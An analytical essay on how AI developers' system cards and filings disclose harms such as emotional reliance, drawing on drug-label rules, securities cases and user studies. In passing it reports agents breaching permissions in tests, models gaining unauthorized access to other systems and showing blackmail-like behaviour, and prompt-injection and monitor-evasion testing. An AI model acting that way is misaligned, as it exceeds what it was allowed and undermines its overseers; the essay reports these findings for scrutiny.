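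Suicide is far graver than a neglected friendship, so a company could reasonably test for suicide risk first. But readers cannot tell from the headings whether Anthropic judged reliance to be minor, covers it under another topic, or publishes on it elsewhere. Anthropic could clarify this in one line under the mental health heading.

### The dots appendix

OpenAI's dots are the clearest case of an important omission, because the company had already linked memory and the ability to complete tasks to user dependence in its GPT-4o system card. A dot is an agent that runs continuously on its own cloud computer. It handles recurring work, uses the services its owner connects, and follows up with its owner through ChatGPT, text messages, email and Slack.

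OpenAI says the appendix is meant to assess the risks of proactive, long-running work. Much of it concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. In one test, OpenAI sent the agents 50,000 simulated emails, of which 16,600 were attacks, and recorded no successful attack. Human testers also posed as colleagues and online shops to try to extract private data. OpenAI checked whether the agents could evade its monitoring, and whether its cyber safeguards worked as well for dots as for Codex, its coding agent.

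OpenAI repeated several alignment tests after giving the model simulated deadlines of between four minutes and a year, to see whether longer deadlines made it behave worse. They mostly did not. In another test, agents worked through a chain of tasks whose permissions changed along the way. OpenAI flagged moderate breaches of the agents' permissions in 8.6% of samples when there were five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% when there were ten, so a shorter test would have understated how often the agents breached their permissions.

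The same reasoning applies to people who use dots, but the appendix does not assess their reliance or list it as an open question. Someone who finds a dot convenient in the first week might, after six months, be unable to say which bills are due or when a friend last wrote. Another person might start to enjoy the messages more than the help. Neither outcome is certain, and someone who hands over an hour of paperwork a day could spend that hour with friends instead.

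OpenAI was probably aware of the risk of emotional reliance, since it tests for it elsewhere in the same card. A more charitable explanation is that OpenAI regards dots as tools for work and errands and considers the model's existing tests sufficient. The appendix does refer readers to the main card for the model's safety training and results. This explanation is less convincing because OpenAI ran new prompt injection and alignment tests on dots, on the grounds that an always-on agent might behave differently from a chatbot. OpenAI may also have withheld information deliberately, but nothing in the appendix suggests that it did.

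To test a system that reviews the agents' riskier actions, OpenAI used records from its own employees' dots, with identifying details removed. It could also have given those employees a short survey about what they had stopped doing for themselves. They would have been an odd sample, since they are unusually familiar with AI and work for OpenAI, and a few weeks of use could not have shown a slow effect. The survey would still have provided more evidence than the appendix has now.

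OpenAI could have listed the gap without doing a study. Under the drug scheme, an entry might read, "Missing information: effects on users' relationships and independence after months of daily use." OpenAI could also have added the entry after release, since it changed the Astra card on three dates in September 2026.

### The problem of length

Developers could reasonably object that their cards are already too long, and that listing everything they haven't measured would make the important findings harder to notice.

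There is some evidence that length is a problem. *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which 235 AI developers, compliance experts and members of the public received either a short card or a full report on a proposed AI system, then wrote an email supporting or opposing it. In all three groups, people with the card finished faster and wrote better emails. The paper also cites an experiment by Bracamonte and colleagues in which non-experts found longer model cards harder to understand, although the short version made them trust the AI slightly less.

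These results support a short summary, but not leaving subjects out. Neither experiment tested whether readers would notice that a risk was missing. A list of gaps can also be short, since ten entries of 150 characters each would add less than 1% to the length of the Astra card as OpenAI first published it.

The list could also go in the summary. OpenAI's safety overview of Astra makes seven points, one of which is that the model's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. OpenAI adds that it is still investigating. A summary that includes an unwelcome, unresolved finding could also include a sentence on what the company has not yet measured in its users.

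Padding is a more serious worry than length. A company required to list its gaps might include every harm its lawyers could imagine, and readers would learn as little as from an untouched template. Reuel and colleagues warn that highlighting gaps could encourage superficial compliance. Drug regulators limit padding by asking only for important risks and for gaps where there is a scientific reason to expect a difference. Emotional reliance on dots would meet that standard because of what OpenAI wrote in 2024, but a vague fear that chatbots will make people less imaginative might not.

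People read long cards, at least when they contain something new. In its card for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic disclosed that in some cases it would alter users' queries without telling them, to avoid helping develop rival frontier models. According to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, the reaction was so negative that Anthropic changed the policy within 48 hours.

Readers can easily overlook a harm that no system card mentions. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that he has reviewed so many system cards that he now concentrates on what is new in each. That is a sensible way to read several hundred pages, but it will rarely reveal a subject that the previous card also left out. If developers included a dated list of unmeasured harms and carried it over from one card to the next, a reader like him could see which harms had been on it for two years.

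## Hedged wording and what it tells the reader

Even when a developer names a harm in its system card, readers may be unable to tell how much the developer knows about it. This is partly because of hedges, words such as "may" and "might", which appear throughout OpenAI's GPT-4o passage on emotional reliance. A hedge can express doubt about how likely a harm is, how severe it would be, whom it would affect, or how strong the evidence is, and readers often cannot tell which doubt the writer meant.

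### What "may" can mean

The word "may" means different things in "peanuts may cause a fatal reaction" and "phone masts may cause headaches". Doctors know that peanuts kill some people, so in the first warning "may" only means that most people can eat them safely. In the second, it means that nobody has good evidence that masts give anyone a headache. A reader unfamiliar with both subjects could easily think the two warnings equally well founded.

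Hedges can also obscure severity. A warning that a chatbot "may affect relationships" could cover both a user who calls his sister slightly less often and a user whose marriage ends.

The three phrases below come from the GPT-4o card. Each rewrite covers likelihood, severity, the people affected and the evidence, and assumes that OpenAI knew no more than it disclosed.

- "may be heightened by the audio capabilities", about people's tendency to treat AI models as human. Rewritten: "We expect people to do this more with a voice than with text, because the voice sounds human, but we have not compared the two. It could affect anyone who uses the voice mode. Treating a chatbot as human does no harm in itself, and we do not know how often harm follows."
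- "language that might indicate forming connections", about testers. Rewritten: "Some testers talked to the model as they might to a friend. We do not know how many did so, or whether any of them felt attached to it. We saw no harm. Many of our testers were specialists looking for faults, so we do not know whether ordinary customers would talk this way."
- "possibly affecting healthy relationships", about users who come to need other people less. Rewritten: "We do not know whether GPT-4o will lead anyone to see less of friends and family. The loss could be as small as a skipped phone call or as large as a marriage. People with close relationships have the most to lose, while lonely people could benefit. We have no evidence for any of this."

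OpenAI hedged all three phrases about equally, although it had heard testers use the language in the second and cited nothing for the third.

OpenAI was more exact elsewhere in the card. It openly called its evidence that background noise and poor audio weaken the model's safeguards "anecdotal", and it gave figures where it had data. For example, the model correctly refused to identify a speaker by voice in 98% of test cases, up from 83% in an early version. To study persuasion, OpenAI surveyed more than 3,800 people in US states without a close Senate race and found that a conversation with the voice model shifted opinions 65% as much as a conversation with a person. OpenAI therefore probably hedged about reliance more because it lacked data than out of a habit of vagueness, but it could have stated that lack directly.

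### What drug labels must say

Drug regulators have set rules for some of this wording. In the United States, section 201.57 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2017) requires a company to add a warning about a clinically significant hazard to a prescription drug's label as soon as there is reasonable evidence that the drug causes it. According to the FDA's *Guidance for Industry* on the warnings section, a causal relationship "need not have been established". The label also has a longer list of adverse reactions, which requires only some basis to believe that the drug caused the event.

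A doctor can infer something about a harm's severity, and the evidence for it, from where it appears on a drug label. A harm in the warnings section matters clinically and is supported by reasonable evidence, while one that appears only in the label's longer list of harms may be minor or less certain.

The FDA (2008) also applied these standards to warnings that companies add on their own initiative. Under its rule, a company can strengthen a warning before the agency approves the change only if it has newly acquired information and sufficient evidence of a causal association. The agency had argued that speculative warnings can make doctors pay less attention to well-founded ones. Public Citizen, a consumer group, objected that the standard of evidence for allowing a warning need not match the standard for requiring one, and that the rule could delay early warnings.

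No rule sets how much evidence of emotional reliance a developer needs before it may mention that harm in a system card, or how much would require it to. OpenAI was free to mention changes in social norms based on a guess, and another developer could omit a harm for which it had good evidence. So readers learn little about the evidence for a harm from its inclusion in a card.

The European Union has gone further by giving words for frequency fixed numerical meanings. For each side effect in a medicine's product information, the company uses one of these terms:

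| Term | Share of patients who experience the side effect |
|---|---|
| Very common | At least 1 in 10 |
| Common | At least 1 in 100, but fewer than 1 in 10 |
| Uncommon | At least 1 in 1,000, but fewer than 1 in 100 |
| Rare | At least 1 in 10,000, but fewer than 1 in 1,000 |
| Very rare | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 |
| Not known | The available data do not allow an estimate |

The frequency category "not known" allows a drug company to list a side effect without estimating how often it occurs. Emotional reliance on GPT-4o would have fit this category in August 2024. OpenAI later estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of attachment. That rate would count as "uncommon", a category that describes frequency but not severity.

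### How people read these words

Most patients don't know the official meanings of words like "common" and "rare". *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information*, a 2026 systematic review, describes an experiment with 120 people taking statins, which lower cholesterol. Those who read that a side effect was "common" estimated a 34.2% chance of it on average, compared with 8.1% among those who read the equivalent number. For a "rare" side effect, the averages were 18.0% and 2.1%. The official band for "rare" goes up to only 0.1%, so the average estimate was at least 180 times too high among people who read the word and at least 21 times too high among those who read the number.

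In two online experiments in the same review, with 148 and 137 participants, people also gave higher estimates from words than from numbers. But in another experiment, with 187 participants, telling people how many in a given group would have each side effect improved accuracy for only two of the four side effects. It also made them more satisfied with the information and less worried about the risk.

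*Risk communication in clinical trials* tested the words in the opposite direction, by giving patients a frequency and asking them to choose the EU term for it. For 1 in 5, 56% correctly chose "very common". For 1 in 200, only 29% chose the official term, "uncommon", while 45% chose "common". For 1 in 4,000, only 24% chose the official term, "rare", while 34% chose "uncommon".

These results are hard to reconcile if people give each word a settled meaning. The statin patients took "common" to mean about one in three, yet nearly half the patients in the other experiment applied the same word to 1 in 200. Perhaps 1 in 200 feels like a lot for a side effect. *What do we know about communicating risk?*, a 2008 review, had already questioned the assumption that one can impose fixed numerical meanings on risk words.

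Whether a risk is described in words or numbers may also affect what people do. *Words or numbers?*, a 2014 meta-analysis, pooled seven comparisons with 532 observations and found that verbal descriptions of side effects influenced hypothetical decisions about taking a medicine more than numbers did. *How does the side‐effect information in patient information leaflets influence peoples’ side‐effect expectations?*, a national survey in England, found that how people interpreted verbal descriptions had little if any effect on whether they expected side effects themselves. For example, a patient may think a side effect affects a third of users and still not expect to have it.

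The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, uses "very likely" for a probability of at least 90% and "very unlikely" for one of at most 10%. In a 2014 study of 25 groups of people in 24 countries, David Budescu and colleagues reported that readers took the IPCC's terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Readers came closer to the intended meanings when the researchers printed the numerical range beside each term.

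In both the IPCC and EU experiments, people read the words for unlikely events as meaning higher probabilities than the official ones. A developer that writes "might" to avoid alarming people about a rare harm may therefore alarm them more than a small number would. This extrapolates from words such as "rare", because the experiments did not test "might", which has no official range.

AI developers could borrow another part of the IPCC's method, which lets authors rate their confidence in a finding, from very low to very high, separately from how likely the outcome is. An author can then write that an outcome is likely but that confidence in this judgement is low, a distinction the word "may" cannot convey.

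### When the risk has already happened

A hedge that was accurate when a company wrote it can later become misleading. US courts have dealt with this problem in the risk factors that public companies give investors. The main decisions come from the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states.

The first case concerned Google+, a social network owned by Alphabet, Google's parent company. According to the investors who sued, Google discovered in early 2018 that a software flaw had exposed users' private data for about three years, and was warned in an internal memo that disclosing the flaw would attract regulators' attention. Alphabet had described security failures in its annual report as something that could happen. In its next two quarterly reports, it told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed. The *Wall Street Journal* revealed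 the flaw in October 2018. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit held that warning of a risk as if it were purely hypothetical can mislead investors when the risk has already materialized.

The court extended the principle in the Facebook case in 2023. Facebook had warned investors in early 2017 that improper access to users' data could harm its business. By then it had known for more than a year that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had improperly obtained such data. Facebook argued that risk factors are about the future and do not promise that nothing has gone wrong before. The court held that the warning could be misleading even if Facebook did not yet know how much the misuse would damage its business. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal, but dismissed it in November 2024 without ruling on the question.

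Both Ninth Circuit decisions came early in the litigation. The court had to assume that the investors' allegations were true, and decided only that parts of their suits could continue.

The GPT-4o card meets this standard fairly well. OpenAI wrote that users "might form" social relationships with the model, but it disclosed the testers' language that prompted the concern in the preceding paragraph. The same sentence would be misleading in a card published today, because OpenAI has since estimated how many of its users show signs of attachment. An accurate version would begin with that estimate and use "might" only for what remains unknown, such as whether those users are worse off.

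The legal rule protects people who buy shares, so a user harmed by relying on a chatbot would need a different claim, such as failure to warn.

### Anthropic's share prospectus

The two kinds of document can now be compared for one developer, because Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on October 26. Companies file an S-1 in the United States before they first sell shares to the public. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that Anthropic's risk factors run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing.

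In several places Anthropic follows the principle from the Alphabet and Facebook cases. It distinguishes a past event from a future risk when it writes that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", as quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). Anthropic also discloses that four of its models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests, and that its models have shown behaviour resembling blackmail.

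Anthropic is less clear about the gravest risk in the filing. It writes that "concerns have been raised", inside the company and elsewhere, that advanced AI without proper safeguards could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors learn how severe the harm would be and that some people worry about it, but not how likely Anthropic thinks it is. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has been more specific. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that he puts the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and plays down the danger. Mills, by contrast, calls the filing unusually candid. They can both be right, since the filing names an extreme outcome but doesn't estimate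 its likelihood.

The filing appears to contain very little about harms to users' wellbeing. According to Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, it mentions overreliance once, in passing, and never mentions the loss of skills. Among the striking warnings Mills lists, the closest to a wellbeing harm is that AI could try to manipulate humans. Anthropic's recent system cards are somewhat more informative, since they at least include mental health evaluations.

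The difference makes sense given whom each document is for. Companies write risk factors to warn investors about what could cost them money. A user who becomes lonelier but keeps paying for his subscription costs Anthropic nothing unless he sues. Chakravorti therefore argues that the company should publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", on the harm its products do to other people. He has a stake in the idea, since he runs a register of AI harms that he offers as a source for the statement. But Anthropic's legal form gives the proposal some support. Because it is a public benefit corporation, its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and its stated public purpose.

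### Can a hedged claim be wrong?

There is a good case for hedging. In August 2024 OpenAI had a few remarks from testers and some reasonable inferences. It would have claimed far more than it knew if it had written either that GPT-4o would damage users' friendships or that the model was safe in this respect. Any percentage would have been invented, and readers might have trusted it too much. Developers would also mention fewer harms if they had to prove each one first. The FDA's "reasonable evidence" standard exists because waiting for proof can mean warning too late.

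The case against hedging is that no evidence could show a hedged claim to be wrong. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that a scientific claim must rule something out. "Users might form social relationships with the AI" rules out nothing, because it is true if half of all users do so, if one in a million does, and arguably if nobody does. The developer can also defend the claim whatever happens, by pointing to the warning if the harm appears and to the word "might" if it doesn't.

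Suppose OpenAI had instead written, "We expect between 0.05% and 1% of weekly users to show signs of heightened attachment by the end of 2025, but this is a guess with little evidence behind it." Its later estimate of 0.15% would have fallen inside that range. An estimate of 3% would have shown that the company had underestimated the problem, and readers could have taken its next forecast less seriously. This wording would have disclosed at least as much uncertainty as the original while giving a forecast that someone could check.

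A probability for a single event is harder to check, because an event with a 20% chance can happen even if the forecast was right. Many forecasts are easier to check together. If a developer gave a 20% chance to each of 30 unrelated harms, about six should occur. If 20 occurred, the developer's estimates were probably too low.

On balance, the critics are right to object to bare hedges such as "might", but not to admissions of uncertainty. A developer with no basis for a number shouldn't make one up. It can write "unknown", as drug companies do with their "not known" category, and explain what it does know. That is more accurate than "might" because it shows readers which part of the claim lacks evidence.

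Legal caution probably explains some of the remaining vagueness. In its S-1, Anthropic warns that its own public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation", and a specific figure would be more useful to a plaintiff's lawyer than a "might". But the Alphabet and Facebook decisions mean that vagueness can also create legal risk, because a company may be sued for continuing to tell investors that a harm "could" happen once it knows the harm has occurred.

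## Measuring model replies and measuring effects on users

A developer that wants to measure a harm it anticipates first has to decide what to count. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he would rather talk to it than to his friends. A researcher could check whether the chatbot replied well, for instance by encouraging him to phone one of them. She could count how many other users say similar things. Or she could find out whether he sees his friends less than he would have without the chatbot.

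A good result on one of these measures does not guarantee a good result on the others. The man may ignore an excellent reply, or he may speak of the chatbot with affection and still keep all his friends. OpenAI's system cards mostly report scores for the replies, which a company can produce before release without contacting users. Finding out whether the man keeps his friends takes months and requires his cooperation.

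### A month with ChatGPT

OpenAI had said in its GPT-4o card that it intended to study emotional reliance further, and in March 2025 it published two linked studies with the MIT Media Lab. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) was a randomized trial. The researchers asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and 981 completed the study. They randomly assigned each participant to text chat, a neutral and professional voice, or a more expressive and engaging voice. They also told participants to discuss a set personal topic each day, a set impersonal topic, or whatever they liked, which made nine groups of about 109 people.

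Participants filled in questionnaires on loneliness (scored from 1 to 4), socializing with family and friends (0 to 5), emotional dependence on the chatbot (1 to 5) and problematic use, meaning compulsive use that causes trouble elsewhere in life (1 to 5). The table shows how the groups differed at the end of the study, adjusted for starting scores and time spent with the chatbot. A dash means the researchers reported no significant difference.

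| Comparison | Loneliness | Socializing | Dependence | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice, compared with text | −0.04 | – | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Engaging voice, compared with text | −0.03 | – | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Personal topics, compared with free choice | +0.03 | – | −0.06 | −0.03 |

These differences are small. The loneliness score is an average of eight answers, so a drop of 0.04 is equivalent to about one person in three moving one answer by one step. At average levels of use, people with either voice ended up slightly less dependent than people who typed, which is the opposite of what OpenAI feared in 2024, when it suggested that a human-sounding voice would encourage attachment.

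People who used the chatbot more each day finished the month lonelier, more dependent and with more problematic use, and they socialized less. The correlation between time spent and the change in socializing was −0.22, so differences in use account for about 5% of the variation in that change. The advantages of voice also faded with longer use. Heavy users of the neutral voice socialized less than heavy users of text.

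But participants chose how long to talk beyond the daily minimum instead of being randomly assigned a time, and those who had fewer social contacts at the start tended to talk slightly longer. A woman whose closest friend moves away during the study may talk to the chatbot more and go out less, without either causing the other.

The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot. Participants' loneliness and socializing both fell slightly over the month, by an average of 0.02 points each. Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the time of year could explain both changes.

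Three other features of the trial limit what it can show about emotional reliance. Only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited (39%) finished, and those who quit may have differed from those who stayed. The researchers first measured dependence at the end of the first week, so the baseline included any attachment that formed in the first few days. Participants used the chatbot for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes. If 0.15% of users show signs of heightened attachment, as OpenAI later estimated, a random sample of 981 would include one or two of them.

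The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that giving ordinary adults one version of ChatGPT instead of another, for a few minutes a day, makes little difference to them within a month. It provides very little evidence about the effects on someone who talks to a chatbot for four hours a night.

### Heavy users in ordinary life

The companion study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode for three months. Users counted as heavy if they ranked among the top 1,000 for voice messages on at least one day of the study. Automated classifiers searched their conversations for emotional cues such as affectionate language, requests for support and pet names, so that staff did not have to read them.

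Even among these users, most showed any given sign rarely or never, often in fewer than 1% of their conversations. The top tenth showed the signs regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. Most users' rates stayed level or fell over the three months, but a small group's rose. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the chatbot caused the increases or something else had happened in those users' lives.

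They also surveyed ChatGPT users and received 4,076 replies, 1,743 of them from heavy users. Only a minority in either group considered ChatGPT a friend. Heavy users were slightly more likely to do so, and to feel distress when its voice or personality changed. The survey appeared as a pop-up on the ChatGPT website, but voice mode was at first available only on phones, so the survey probably missed many of the people it was meant to reach.

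About 400 people had answered the survey and held enough English conversations for the classifiers to analyse. Those who called ChatGPT a friend showed more emotional signs in their conversations, which suggests that the classifiers detect something real. But both measures concern how people feel about the chatbot, and neither shows whether they are worse off.

In the trial, where the researchers decided who got a voice, they found no clear sign that voice made users more emotional, and by several measures the text users were the most emotional group. On the platform, where users chose for themselves, voice conversations triggered most of the classifiers between three and ten times as often as text conversations, probably because people who want an emotional conversation choose to have it aloud. A developer with only the platform data could easily have wrongly blamed voice.

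### Later trials

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied the chatbot's manner more precisely in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They adjusted the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B, which anyone can download and modify, to make it more or less "relationship-seeking". The most relationship-seeking version was warm, told jokes and claimed to have feelings, while the least was cold and formal. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% finished.

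The warmer versions of the chatbot made people more attached than the colder ones did. They increased people's sadness when conversations ended by 6 points on a 100-point scale, their feeling of being understood by 10 points, and their intention to seek AI companionship in future by nearly 6 points. On average, they did not make people measurably better or worse off. The difference in emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05), and the difference in social health, which combined loneliness and contact with others, was 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10).

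An average like this can hide harm to a few people. If one user in 50 got worse by a full standard deviation and nobody else changed, the average would fall by only 0.02 standard deviations, well inside the interval. Kirk and colleagues therefore also looked at individuals, and found that 23% of participants came to like the chatbot less over the month while becoming sadder to leave it, which they regard as a possible sign of dependency. They estimate that giving 23 people a warmer version instead of a colder one leads to one additional person with this pattern.

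The behavioural evidence was weaker. At the end of the study, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. On average, the warmer versions did not get significantly more goodbyes than the colder ones.

Other researchers have included a comparison group without a chatbot, which the OpenAI and MIT trial lacked. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people spent at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either using a companion chatbot or playing word games. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or the effect on their relationships. The chatbot group reported a stronger desire to connect with other people after one and two weeks, but the difference had disappeared by the end of the third. That early difference is the opposite of what one would expect if chatbots reduced the desire for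 human company, as OpenAI suggested they might.

An AI system designed to help may do better. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a trial of an AI wellbeing programme for students, in which loneliness fell more steeply over the semester among students who had the programme than among those who did not. Because loneliness fell in both groups, a trial without a comparison group would have overstated the programme's effect.

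*Living with AI Companions* (2026), a study of people who use Character.AI to talk to invented characters, found that sustained companionship with the characters predicted lower wellbeing, and that less contact with other people accounted for the link. This is close to what OpenAI described in 2024. The study surveyed users more than once, which is better than surveying them once, but it did not assign anyone to use the app, so the people who kept using it for company may have been those whose social lives were already shrinking.

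So far, trials in the general population have found no clear average harm from a few weeks of light use, while studies of people who choose heavy or companion use have found worse outcomes but have not established the cause. Both findings could be true of the same product, because a chatbot might have no effect on most people and a large effect on a few. A short trial of typical adults is poorly suited to detecting that pattern.

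### What Anthropic found in Claude conversations

Anthropic has studied its users through their conversations but has not followed them over time. Its *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) started from about 4.5 million conversations and classed 2.9% of them as "affective", meaning that the person came to Claude for emotional or psychological reasons, such as relationship advice, coaching or company. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of conversations.

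Users' language tended to become slightly more positive during these conversations, which Anthropic calls reassuring. But as Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote, people often begin by describing a problem and then discuss what to do about it, so their later messages would sound more cheerful even if they felt no better. Anthropic also says that it did not analyse individual users over time or examine extreme patterns of use, and had not yet studied whether pleasant conversations lead to dependency.

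The share also depends on which conversations are counted. In a separate analysis of one million conversations, Anthropic found that about 6% sought personal advice, according to the University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice*. That category includes questions about careers and money, which many people could ask without any emotional need.

In *Who's in Charge?*, an Anthropic-led study, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring harm. They analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for "disempowerment", which they define as users ending up with false beliefs, adopting value judgments that are not really their own, or acting against their own values. They counted conversations with the potential for disempowerment separately from those in which it visibly happened.

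The most common severe problem, found in 0.076% of conversations, was the potential to distort a user's view of reality, for instance when Claude confirmed a user's belief that conspirators were following them. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations daily. In 0.048% of conversations the user appeared to have adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% the user had taken an action that seemed to conflict with their values. Some users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted, then came back to say they regretted it.

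Sharma and colleagues treat these last two figures as minimums, because someone who regrets following a chatbot's advice may never return to say so. More than 95% of their classifier's ratings fell within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but this measure counts "moderate" as a match for "severe".

The study covers attachment and reliance as conditions that might make disempowerment more likely. In severe cases, users consulted Claude about almost everything, including whether to shower or eat first. Severe attachment and severe reliance each appeared in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. Disempowerment tended to be greater in conversations with more attachment or reliance. The same language model rated all three from the same transcript, so some of that link may come from how the model judges needy users.

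Sharma and colleagues also found that users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment than to conversations in general. User ratings, which developers commonly use in training, are therefore a poor guide to whether a chatbot is good for people.

### Counting users who show signs of reliance

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 27, 2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages show signs of heightened attachment. If these users sent an average number of messages, about one in five of their messages would show such signs. They probably send more than average, which would make the share lower and the signs harder to spot.

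OpenAI stresses that the estimates may change materially as its methods improve, and explains in a footnote that a search for rare conversations always produces false alarms. A hypothetical example shows how serious this problem can be. Suppose a detector correctly flags 90% of reliant users (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 99% of everyone else (its specificity), and it is applied to a million users, of whom 1,500 (0.15%) are reliant.

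- It flags 90% of the 1,500 reliant users, which is 1,350 people.
- It also flags 1% of the other 998,500 users, which is 9,985 people.
- The share of flags that are correct is 1,350 ÷ (1,350 + 9,985), or about 12%.

A detector that sounds excellent would therefore be wrong about seven out of every eight people it flagged, because so few users are reliant. If 15% of users were reliant, the same detector would be right about 94% of the people it flagged.

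The consequences depend on what the developer does with the flags. Suggesting a break to someone who doesn't need one does very little harm. Restricting that person's account or telling their parents would be a serious mistake, and a developer who responded to this detector's flags that way would make it in the large majority of cases.

False alarms also distort the count. The imaginary detector flags 1.1% of users, more than seven times the true share. OpenAI's 0.15% cannot be the raw output of a detector like that, since the false alarms alone would exceed it. If a much better detector flagged 0.15% of users, while catching 90% of the reliant ones and wrongly flagging 1 in 1,000 of the rest, the true share would be about 0.06% and most of the flags would be false. If a detector flagged 0.15% with no false alarms but missed half the reliant users, the true share would be 0.3%.

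OpenAI may have corrected for errors like these, but its post doesn't give the sensitivity or specificity of its method, so 0.15% is a rough estimate that could easily be off by a factor of two in either direction. It is also a weekly figure, and the share of users affected over a year would be higher if different people go through periods of attachment at different times.

Estimates of how common reliance is depend heavily on the definition. OpenAI counted something much narrower than Kirk and colleagues, who found in a survey before their trial that 33% of participants had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so daily.

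### OpenAI's scores for replies

Most published numbers on emotional reliance are scores for the model's replies. They come from offline evaluations, which test the model on prepared conversations outside real use. OpenAI's first version used long, difficult conversations, often containing bad replies from older models. A language model graded whether the new model's next reply broke OpenAI's policies. A score of 0.95 means 95% of replies passed.

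| Model | Type of test | Score for emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 version | Prepared conversations | 0.507 |
| GPT-5, October 2025 version | Prepared conversations | 0.976 |
| GPT-5.1, November 2025 | Prepared conversations | Instant 0.945, Thinking 0.785 |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | Prepared conversations | Instant 0.938, Thinking 0.955 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June 2026 version | Simulated users | 0.989 |
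| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 version | Simulated users | 0.961 |

The October 2025 jump, from 50% to 97% in OpenAI's rounded figures, is the most impressive result in the table. The test probably exaggerates the improvement, because OpenAI built it from its older models' failures, and a test built that way tends to make the newer model look better by comparison.

Other measures from the same month show smaller gains. The share of failing replies fell by 95% on the automated test, but OpenAI estimates that it fell by about 80% in real conversations. Clinicians who compared 507 replies found 42% fewer undesirable ones from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. The other figures compare GPT-5 with a different older model, so the results don't conflict, but a reader who saw only the 97% would overestimate the improvement.

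The clinicians also disagreed with each other fairly often. Across mental health, emotional reliance and suicide, they agreed on whether a reply was desirable in 71% to 77% of cases, and some of that agreement would occur by chance. If each clinician called half the replies desirable at random, two of them would agree 50% of the time, so 71% to 77% is roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement. If each approved 80% of replies at random, they would agree 68% of the time, which is only a little below the real figures. A score of 97% therefore means that replies nearly always satisfied OpenAI's policy as its grader applied it, not that clinicians would approve 97% of them, since clinicians often disagree about which replies are desirable.

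OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that both versions of GPT-5.1 scored slightly worse on emotional reliance than the models they replaced. It compares these scores with online measurements, which are estimates from real users' conversations during a trial of the new models before launch. For GPT-5.1 Instant, the online measurements also suggested a decline, though with low statistical confidence. For GPT-5.1 Thinking, they showed an improvement with high confidence, despite its lower score.

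OpenAI explains that the offline test is close to a worst case, while the online figures reflect what users actually say. This explanation is reasonable, and OpenAI was candid to publish the contradictory results. A lower score on the offline test therefore does not reliably indicate worse replies in ordinary use, let alone worse effects on users.

In December, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) described the GPT-5.2 models as especially improved on emotional reliance, but only the Thinking version's score rose, from 0.785 to 0.955. The Instant version's score fell from 0.945 to 0.938, a change small enough to be noise.

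By August 2026 OpenAI had switched to a different kind of test of emotional reliance for adults. A second AI plays a difficult user and responds to the model, and the grader checks every reply instead of only the last. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for that month's ChatGPT update, reports a score of 0.961 for GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 0.989 for the model it replaced. The share of failing replies had risen from 1.1% to 3.9%. OpenAI does not consider the lower score a statistically significant decline, although it does consider a larger drop in the self-harm score significant. It saw no increase in undesirable replies in online tests and said it would investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

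This score counts single replies, but a person who becomes attached to a chatbot experiences the whole conversation, and a score for whole conversations would look worse. If each reply had an independent 3.9% chance of failing, a conversation with 20 replies would have a 55% chance of containing at least one failure, compared with 20% at the earlier rate. The true figures would be lower if failures cluster in certain conversations, as they probably do, and the simulated users are also harder to handle than real ones.

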